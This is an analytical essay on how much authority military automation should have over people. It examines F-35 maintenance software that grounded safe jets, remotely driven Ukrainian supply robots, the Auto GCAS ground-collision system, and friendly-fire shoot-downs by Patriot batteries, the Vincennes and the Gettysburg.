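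These figures come from individual sites, and some are staff estimates, so they do not give a false-alarm rate for the whole fleet. The Pentagon could not have supplied one, because it had no measures of ALIS's performance. False alarms came from the aircraft as well as from the records. Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Executive Officer Defends Fighter's Logistics System Against Congressional Criticism* reports that Christopher Bogdan, an earlier head of the programme, admitted that the aircraft's own diagnostics sometimes reported faults that did not exist.

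Squadron leaders could overrule ALIS and fly a jet that it had grounded, and at one site they commonly did so with more than 20 bad records on a single aircraft. This human check kept safe jets flying, but it also made overruling the system a habit. Staff warned GAO that a squadron that constantly ignores alerts might one day ignore a real one. They also worried that someone would overlook a critical entry in a spreadsheet. One commander normally made his mechanics fix the data before a flight, but said that in a war his squadron would fly without the corrected data and accept the risk.

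The risk depends on the part. A mechanic can see that a new pump is in the right place and works. But looking at a used part with a fatigue limit won't show how many hours it has flown, so if its record is missing, the mechanic has much weaker evidence that it is safe.

### What ODIN has changed

The Pentagon announced a replacement, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), in January 2020. Its clearest improvement so far is in the hardware. Military Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026) reports that the new computers fit in two cases that together weigh about 140 pounds, whereas an ALIS server can weigh more than 800 pounds. The new computers also run the ALIS software about twice as fast.

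A squadron can therefore have ODIN computers and still be using ALIS. New software was due to reach squadrons from 2023 but was delayed to 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025*. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still described ODIN as "replacing ALIS" in *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the year to September 2025. It urged the programme to fix security flaws in the ALIS software before moving it to ODIN. Lockheed Martin's current order for the transition runs until December 2026.

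The test office also reported that pilots sometimes have to reset an F-35's mission systems in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. ALIS cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them. A squadron could therefore have a safe jet grounded over a missing pump record while a jet with unstable software appears healthy in ALIS. DOT&E wants ODIN to record the resets.

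The Pentagon has made more progress on measurement. In April 2026 it showed GAO that it now tracks ODIN's performance, including how quickly people can complete certain maintenance tasks, and ODIN's effect on the fleet. GAO accepted this as meeting its 2020 recommendation to measure how the system affects the fleet. The Pentagon can now find out whether part records still ground safe jets, but GAO did not report that the Pentagon had solved that problem.

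F-35s could fly at least one of their missions 67 per cent of the time in fiscal year 2021 and 44 per cent in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Officials blamed scarce parts, corrosion and new jets that arrived unfit for missions because their software was late. The programme office found that mechanics had been waiting for parts to run out before ordering more, although they had data that could have predicted the best time to order. The Pentagon also still lacked a full account of which spare parts it owned and where they were. Buying parts in advance depends on these inventory records, which are a separate problem from the records that ground a jet. Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, who now runs the programme, told senators in June that its support system was built for 700 to 800 aircraft and serves more than 1,300 (*Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello*,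 2026).

### Ukraine's supply robots

An F-35 mechanic can overrule the software with some confidence because the aircraft is a few steps away. Supply robots in Ukraine, however, are meant to keep people away from where the work happens. Russia uses drones to hunt vehicles and soldiers on the roads to the front, so carrying water to a trench can be as dangerous as defending the trench.

Ukrainian robots completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions from January to November 2026, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly total more than quadrupled over that period to 31,769 in November, or more than 1,000 a day. Units log each mission in DELTA, and specialists at Brave1, a state-backed defence technology group, verify it. Andrii Kupriianov, a battalion commander, estimated that robots handled about 80 per cent of frontline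 supply in the Third Army Corps, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). His estimate covers only that corps, not the whole army.

One ground robot can carry up to 500 kilograms and tow broken robots back for repair, according to *A Ukrainian ground robot hauls up to 500 kg* (Vivdych, 2026). *Ukraine's ground robots just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that in November the National Guard received a car-sized robot that carries 1.5 tons or three wounded soldiers.

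The ministry's count does not include a loss rate. It covers completed missions, so it probably leaves out a robot that a drone destroys on the way out. Purchases give only a rough idea of losses. UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* reports that Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 ground robots between January and July 2026. If September's total fell between those of August and November, robots completed between 80,000 and 91,000 missions in those seven months, or about four for each robot ordered. That is too few to suggest that most robots last for months of daily runs, but it does not establish a loss rate, because the army was expanding its fleet, may not have received every robot it ordered and uses some for combat.

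Losing a supply robot matters even with nobody on board, because somebody still has to deliver the water. Vivdych reports Ukraine's claim that its strikes on Russian ground robots are forcing Russia to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back on supply runs. People may also have to go out when a robot breaks down or gets stuck. A photograph from 12 November shows a Ukrainian crew helping a robot that had driven onto sand between Kramatorsk and Druzhkivka. If another robot can tow the stranded one, soldiers can stay under cover.

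### Removing the person from danger

The ministry does not say in how many of these missions the robots drove themselves. It describes the machines as "remotely operated", and a self-driven run was still unusual enough to make the news in late November. Most of the robots therefore appear to have a remote human driver.

The driver watches video from the robot and steers over a link such as Starlink satellite internet, a mobile network or Wi-Fi. Remote control has taken the driver out of danger, but the driver still decides whether an object on the track is a branch or a mine, and whether to wait, turn back or drive on at speed when a drone is circling.

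Automation can also remove human judgement without removing people from danger. When a ship's gun is on automatic, the machine decides when to fire, but the sailors are still under attack. The lives that remotely driven supply robots save are therefore not evidence for letting machines decide, because distance is what protects the driver. A robot that drove itself would protect that person better only if the driver would otherwise have to stay near the front to keep a signal.

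Distance makes the driver's judgement worse in some respects. A camera shows less than a person on the spot would see and hear, and the picture may freeze. A driver who is not in danger may also attempt runs that nobody would attempt in a truck. That is usually an advantage when the load is water, but in an evacuation the wounded soldier is still in danger, and no crew is on board to stop the bleeding if a bandage slips. Commanders may reasonably accept these risks when the alternative is to risk two more soldiers or to leave the wounded where they are. But someone has to weigh the risk for each patient, and decide who goes first if four people need a robot that carries three.

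Ukrainian troops scanned a route with a laser and built a three-dimensional map of it, and an AI system then drove a robot along the route for almost 20 kilometres with no one steering, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*. The crew watched for mines and Russian drones instead. Steering is the repetitive part of the driver's job and the easiest to hand over, while people kept the job of noticing what had changed since the scan, such as a new mine. Out-of-date target databases cause the same kind of error as an out-of-date map, with much worse results.

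This looks like a good division of work for a single run with an attentive crew. But if an average mission took two hours to drive, November's missions would have needed more than 2,000 hours of steering a day, so commanders have a strong reason to let one person supervise several robots. That person would be on the loop for each robot, watching several screens where little happens most of the time. Bainbridge doubted that anyone could do this well for more than about half an hour.

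## A machine that takes the controls: automatic ground collision avoidance

In many American fighter jets, software called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, can take the controls for a few seconds when the jet is about to fly into the ground, without waiting for the pilot's approval. The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin spent nearly three decades developing it, and its record is probably the best military argument for letting a machine override a person.

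### Why sound aircraft hit the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. The military calls this controlled flight into terrain, even when the pilot is unconscious. In a hard turn, the force on a pilot can rise to several times normal gravity, or several G, and drain blood from the brain until the pilot passes out. Other pilots stay awake but lose track of which way is up. Brian Pinkston, a former Air Force flight surgeon, explained in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* that in poor visibility the inner ear gets used to a gradual bank, so the pilot stops feeling it. A pilot may also watch a target for too long.

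Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 per cent of aircraft losses to such crashes. The laboratory (AFRL) has also attributed 75 per cent of the deaths to them, but roughly half of F-16 losses, so the 26 per cent may cover more types of aircraft.

Earlier systems only sounded a warning. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why warnings alone were not enough. False alarms made pilots doubt the warnings, an unconscious pilot could not respond to them, and a disoriented pilot might not recognise them or might fly the wrong manoeuvre.

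### The last moment for a recovery

Auto GCAS has two main parts, a monitor and a controller, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version for other aircraft. The monitor repeatedly predicts the jet's path and looks up the height of the ground along it in a stored digital map. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the controller takes over. It rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 G until the jet is clear of the ground, as DCMA reports, and then returns control to the pilot.

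The height a jet needs to pull out of a dive depends heavily on how it is flying. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second (about 490 knots) drops about 175 metres if it takes one second to roll upright. A 5-G pull, of which one G only offsets gravity, then takes it through an arc with a radius of about 1.6 kilometres, and it loses another 465 metres before it is level. The total is about 640 metres. In a 20-degree dive at the same speed, the jet needs only about 180 metres. A system that always acted at 640 metres would be barely in time for the steep dive and would interrupt much ordinary low flying.

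The designers therefore measured danger in time rather than height. To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They rated their anxiety afterwards, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues define the "nuisance budget" as the time between the moment pilots would stop regarding a recovery as premature and the last moment at which the hardest possible recovery would clear the ground. A test pilot named Flynn, who worked on the F-16 and F-35 systems, told Aviation Today (2018) that testing had pointed to 1.5 seconds. In the 45-degree dive, the jet falls about 265 metres in that time, so the system would have to start the recovery between 905 and 640 metres up.

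### Why avoiding the ground comes last

Lyons and colleagues list the system's design priorities in order: do no harm, do not impede, avoid collision. The FAA VAIL Project explains that avoiding collision comes last, though it is the system's purpose, because a wrong pull-up can itself kill someone. A system that cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is should therefore do nothing. If the system keeps interrupting normal flying, pilots will switch it off. Unwanted pull-ups could also distract or disorient a pilot who had been flying well.

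Under this order, the system does not intervene when the data are doubtful or the danger is uncertain, and in some of those cases the pilot will crash. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash in the historical record.

Testing supported the choice. Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 evaluated flights without a failure. If each pull-up was an independent trial, the failure rate in those conditions was very probably below 0.2 per cent. That figure is weak evidence of how the system would perform in conditions outside the tests, such as a navigation fault the testers did not anticipate.

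A conscious pilot can override a pull-up or turn the system off. Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's display move together as the jet nears the point of activation, so the pilot can see a pull-up coming and avoid it. By the definitions used for the ship's gun, the pilot is on the loop while conscious and out of the loop while unconscious. However, a disoriented pilot who feels level could override a correct pull-up. The designers chose a manoeuvre that pilots already learn in training, which should make it easier to recognise, and the recovery goes ahead unless the pilot acts to stop it.

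### Counting the people it saved

Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said in December 2026 that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel's defence ministry has just signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit the system to its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

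*Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) reports that Air Force Safety Center officials counted 11 F-16s and three F-22s saved, with 15 people alive as a result. Adding those three F-22s to Lockheed's figure would give 15 aircraft and 16 people. Lockheed's F-16 total is only one higher than the Safety Center's was four years earlier, so either saves have become rarer or the company has been slow to update its number.

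Popular Science describes why the Safety Center and Lockheed disagree about how many F-22s the system has saved. Both count a June 2020 incident over Alaska, in which a disoriented pilot had rolled the jet to 135 degrees, past the vertical, and was descending at about 600 miles an hour when the system pulled up. The jet was about 2,600 feet above the ground when it recovered. The Safety Center also counts two incidents that Lockheed excludes, following a separate Defense Department analysis. In 2021 the system recovered an F-22 from a steep dive over the Pacific, and in 2016 a pilot over the Gulf of Mexico heard an alert and pulled up unaided. Any count of saves depends on judging what the pilot would otherwise have done, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious and much harder when the pilot was awake. The 2016 incident is evidence that the warning worked, but not evidence about the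 system taking the controls.

The clearest cases involve blackouts. In 2016 a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. Fighter Sweep reports that the system acted at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that the student came round during the recovery and helped complete it by pulling harder. Two more pilots blacked out over Nevada in 2020, and the system took over at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 in the other, according to Popular Science.

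By 2022 all active F-22s, nearly all the Air Force's F-35As and roughly two-thirds of its F-16s had the system. The F-35 began receiving it about seven years ahead of schedule (Lockheed Martin, 2019). The F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 crashes over the life of a fleet that should exceed 3,200 aircraft. In 2018 Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no plans to put it on airliners in the near future.

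### The crashes that still happened

Two F-16 pilots died in late 2014 after becoming disoriented, one over the Gulf of Mexico and one on approach to a base in the Middle East. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the Air Force had only begun fitting the system that September.

The crash of a Thunderbirds display jet on 4 April 2018 is harder to classify. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the pilot pulled 8.56 G at the start of a downward half-loop, passed out and stopped flying the aircraft about 3,500 feet above the ground. At that dive angle, nobody could have recovered the jet below 2,300 feet, and it was falling at roughly 640 feet a second, so the chance to save it lasted less than two seconds. The pilot began to pull back at about 400 feet. The safety officer's radio call to recover came just as the jet hit the ground.

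The board blamed the blackout, and its account of the dive includes no automatic pull-up. Auto GCAS was therefore absent, switched off, inhibited or ineffective, and which of these it was matters a great deal in judging the system. Given this crash, the FAA VAIL Project's claim that the F-16 had no accidents of this kind in more than eight years since installation can be true only of jets in which the system was fitted and working.

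The Torch's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* describes another crash, which destroyed the aircraft but caused no serious injury. Whether or not that jet had Auto GCAS, there would have been good reason for a system with these priorities not to take control, because the fault that misled the pilot could also have given the software false data.

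### How pilots came to trust it

Many pilots disliked the idea at first. In Cremedas's article, Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Safety Center, recalled their attitude as "I don't like the computer flying my airplane". Pilots could turn the system off, so their opinion of it affected how many of them it could save.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who cared most about false alarms. They also valued the system's reliability, the arrows on the display and the familiar pull-up. Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied how the test pilots' organisation and culture affected their trust (*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*). But test pilots knew far more about the system than the squadrons that would receive it, so the laboratory followed ordinary F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018. Ho, Sadler and colleagues published the first year's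 results (*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, 2017), and Lyons summarised all three years (*Trust Research in AFRL*, 2021).

| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust in the system | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

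In the first year pilots knew little about the system, early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it off. Trust rose as pilots learned how it behaved and stories of saves spread. Lyons calls the video of the system saving a student a tipping point. Pilots also practised with a related function that lets a conscious pilot trigger the recovery, so they knew the manoeuvre before they needed it. In the second year they complained about a new kind of unwanted activation, and by the third a fix was on its way.

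The sample shrank by about 40 per cent, so some of the change may reflect who was still answering. The influence of one video is also slightly uncomfortable, since a dramatic success can build trust in a system whose failures nobody films. Still, the pilots had growing experience to check the stories against. If the activation rate is the share of pilots who had experienced an activation, about 35 of the 103 interviewed in the third year had. The whole F-16 fleet had fewer than ten confirmed saves at that point, so most activations happened to pilots who were probably not about to die, yet the pilots still trusted the system.

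Too much trust would also be a problem. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might fly more aggressively if they expected the system to rescue them, and might use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they could go. By the third year, pilots were using the arrows when strafing, which means diving to shoot at a target on the ground. Lyons lists this as a sign of acceptance, but it is close to the use that Lyons and colleagues had warned about in the earlier paper.

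### When overriding a person is safe

Pilots don't want to hit the ground, so Auto GCAS has one clear goal and doesn't have to balance competing aims or infer the pilot's plan. But pilots often want to fly close to the ground, and some units turned the system off for formation flying, where a sudden pull-up could endanger the next aircraft. Late activation matters so much because the goal is clear only in the last second or two.

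The terrain data are unusually good because terrain doesn't move and an enemy can't disguise it. The position data are less secure because the system AFRL describes relies on GPS, which can fail or be jammed. The quality of protection also varies among jets fitted with the system. The F-22 has no moving terrain profile and instead uses a minimum height that the pilot sets, so a wrong setting weakens the protection.

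Auto GCAS's errors of commission are much easier to notice than its errors of omission. A pilot who gets an unwanted 5-G pull-up notices it, can override it and will complain about it afterwards, and the engineers used such complaints to improve the system. An unnecessary pull-up usually wastes only a few seconds of a training flight. But when the system wrongly stays inactive, the error becomes obvious only when the aircraft crashes and the pilot dies.

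The arrangement also avoids most of the problems Bainbridge warned about, because the pilot keeps the skill by flying, while the computer can monitor for hours without the decline in attention that a person would have.

There is also no time for a person to decide. In the Thunderbirds crash, a supervisor would have had under two seconds to notice that the pilot had blacked out and act, and the pilot could not have approved anything. A human decision would come too late, but that does not make the machine's decision correct. A Patriot air-defence battery may also have only seconds to respond, and its computer could misidentify what is flying towards it.

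## Air defence: the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. While Auto GCAS only has to locate the ground, a Patriot battery has to identify an approaching object and determine which side it belongs to, and an enemy has every reason to make that difficult.

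### From radar to launch

A typical Patriot battery has a radar, a control station, several launchers and support vehicles, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. The system's designers meant it to shoot down aircraft, but newer versions can also hit ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and attack drones.

A computer combines the radar's measurements of each object into a track, which records the object's position, height, speed and direction. The computer compares the track with stored criteria and displays a symbol for what the object appears to be, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The crew in the control station then have to consider what the radar cannot measure, such as flight plans and reports from other units, and decide whether their rules allow them to fire.

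John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains how the crew's role depends on the system's mode. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a human is on the loop. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

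Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few other objects would have been flying there, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases, and complains that automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. The Army initially told crews not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds.

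### How a friendly aircraft identifies itself

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground unit sends a coded question by radio, and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. IFF has several modes, which can work in parallel. In Iraq, all coalition aircraft used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, and military aircraft could also reply in Mode 4, which is encrypted.

A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may have lost power, or the Patriot battery may not have the code it needs to query the aircraft. If one transponder in 500 fails and 1,000 friendly aircraft fly in a day, on average two will be silent, just as an enemy missile would be. The crew then have to rely on the object's behaviour and on what other units know about it.

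### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into the shoot-down.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. Their rules allowed them to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they did. The target was an RAF Tornado, and its two airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

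The computer misclassified the jet because its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base matched them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The jet's IFF had probably lost power, and the cockpit might not have displayed the fault. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any interrogation during the mission. The Air Force had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew thought theirs was working and so had no reason to use it.

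The battery also lacked the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely, though the codes could have helped only if the transponder could still reply in Mode 1 despite the fault. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which was a more serious gap. The crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

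The Ministry of Defence also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But if the symbol had been correct, the crew could have lost their radar and their lives by waiting.

By this account, people decided to fire, whereas Hawley links both shoot-downs to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The difference may have mattered little on the night, because the crew relied on the same radar and IFF check that had led to the computer's error. Their approval therefore provided almost no independent safeguard.

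### The F-16 that attacked a radar

Within days, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter attacked the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* identifies the jet as an F-16CJ, a version the US Air Force uses to hunt enemy radars.

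Such a jet has a receiver that warns the pilot when an air-defence radar is tracking it. The warning doesn't show that the radar's operators are friendly and have made a mistake. Public accounts don't make clear how long this pilot had or what the Patriot crew saw on their screen. A missile flying at a kilometre a second would cover 40 kilometres in 40 seconds, so a pilot who waits for certainty may not survive. A false track can also endanger the battery's own crew, because a pilot who thinks they are under attack may fire back.

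### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. Hawley reports that they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could then stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* when Patriot operators saw what appeared to be an Iraqi ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired, killing White.

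Under the standby rule, an ordinary order to prepare had become an order to fire, but the director thought someone would still have to decide to launch. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

His account gives no timings, but the missile's flight time sets a rough limit on how long the operators had. A ballistic missile with a range of 150 kilometres, about that of Iraq's short-range weapons, is in the air for around three minutes. The operators would have had less than that, because the radar must first detect the missile and the interceptor needs time to reach it.

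Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that two batteries and the coordination centre had each mistaken White's F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley writes that there was no missile and that radar interference had created a false track. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the supposed target, and the seeker found the jet, which happened to be nearby.

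The remedy depends on which account is correct. If the operators misidentified a real jet, better IFF might have saved White. If they fired at a false track, there was no aircraft to reply to an IFF signal, and the operators needed a way to recognise interference.

The inquiry also found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but its public summary gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight, because he believed the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. An abort was technically possible, but the director would have had to realise during the missile's flight that the launch was unintended and the target was false.

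### What the Defense Science Board concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. It also blamed poor identification systems and the fact that Patriot's data could not be combined with data from other sensors. These technical problems fit the Tornado case closely, because an operator with more authority but the same limited data might well have fired anyway.

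According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board was "puzzled" that the identification problem never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

It nevertheless called Patriot a "substantial success", as Fox News reported. According to the official count in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and crews let six others go because they were predicted to land harmlessly. Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, two of them against friendly aircraft.

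A computer can be very accurate and still produce a record like this. Suppose that Patriot radars had tracked friendly aircraft 10,000 times and that the computer had mistaken only two of those tracks for missiles. It would have been right about friendly aircraft 99.98 per cent of the time, yet two of the 11 launches would have been at friendly aircraft. Tests on a range would measure the accuracy rate, but the share of launches at friendly aircraft is closer to what a crew needs to know when a missile symbol appears. That share depends on the numbers of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles. A crew that distrusted every symbol would have spared both jets but failed to stop the nine missiles.

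### Trained to trust, left to watch

Hawley argues that the Army made these accidents likely long before 2003. Its success in 1991 left it complacent, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. Crews practised set drills and learned to trust the system without question. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry also found that the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that the training neglected false alarms.

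The crews then had to monitor the system. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the laboratory how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People do this badly, as laboratory studies of vigilance have also found. Hawley adds a version of Bainbridge's problem of sudden takeover. When the alarm comes, the crew have to work out what is happening in the airspace during the same minute they need for the decision.

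He concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. US law and policy had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, developers and users treated having somebody at the console as enough to meet the requirement.

Hawley thinks that automatic operation is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, and that operators who trust the system too little could then be overwhelmed. He wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when to trust the computer and when to question it. He also wants developers to test how people use a system while there is still time to redesign it. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the Patriot accidents and the USS Vincennes disaster of 1988 partly to the way the US military buys and develops software.

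He has a personal stake in this account, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He also concedes that specialists like him can predict what kinds of error will occur but not how many or when. Training would not have fixed the Tornado's faulty transponder or the battery's lack of radios. The case for training is strongest where a crew had some chance to doubt what the screen showed, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did for about a minute.

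### What the Army changed

The first remedy, putting launchers on standby, failed within two weeks. After White's death the Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. Every launch now needed its specific approval, which was often too slow against a ballistic missile. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Its crews launched nothing more, and by luck Iraq had no more ballistic missiles for them to shoot at. The restriction prevented further accidents, but nobody learned how much harm it would have done under attack. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to approve launches.

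The Army later added more oversight of launch decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong. Trainees began to practise situations like those of 2003 and to learn how to query the computer's classification. Fourteen years after the accidents, however, the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved people out of the job before they became fully proficient. Hawley reported that the changes had helped, but that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

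The British Ministry of Defence set out to have an air controller check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and to make the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure. These measures address the fault more directly than greater vigilance by a Patriot crew would, because pilots would learn that their IFF was not working while they could still act.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed about 290 people. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that links radar, displays and missiles. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly and the crew made the error.

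The airliner took off at 10.17 a.m. local time from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and there had been intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. Within about three minutes, a crew member reported an IFF signal on a military code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was sending only a civilian code. The operator had pointed the IFF set at the airfield, and the set did not follow a moving track unless somebody adjusted it by hand, so it had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew continued to identify the contact as an F-14, even though the ship's main radar system held only the civilian code throughout and one officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight.

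Captain Will Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, but at 20 miles he chose to wait. The aircraft did not answer the ship's warnings. Then a petty officer began to report that it was losing height and gaining speed, as an attacker might, although the data tapes show that it was climbing steadily. The petty officer had the correct height on his screen, and the senior officer who passed his reports to Rogers could have checked it at his own console. The senior officer later said he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Medical experts suggested that under stress the petty officer had fitted what he saw to the attack he expected.

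Rogers had known of the aircraft for about four minutes and had less than one minute to make his final decision. He turned the firing key seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner. The large screens he was using could not display height as it changed.

The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the reports began only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision and an unidentified aircraft was still approaching the ship. An admiral from Central Command led the investigation, so it was not independent, and the chairman put the main blame on Iran. But the investigation's central finding is credible because the ship's tapes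 contradicted the crew's account.

More human control did not prevent the error on *Vincennes*. People identified the aircraft, relayed its height by voice and decided to fire, and they introduced false information at two of those steps. A machine might not have spared the airliner either. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and a computer with criteria as broad as Patriot's might have fired on an unidentified contact that ignored warnings, perhaps at 20 miles, where Rogers held fire. The Department of Defense investigation led to the more modest proposal of examining ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

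### The Gettysburg and Kuwait

A more recent case involved both faulty equipment and poor human decisions. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, during attacks by Yemen's Houthi forces, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

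The ship's screens labelled the jets "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. They also wrongly believed that IFF and Link 16, a data network that shares friendly units' positions, were working properly, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire.

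TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the equipment. IFF had failed repeatedly in the weeks before the shoot-down, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The Navy found that the IFF problem affected other ships, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident.

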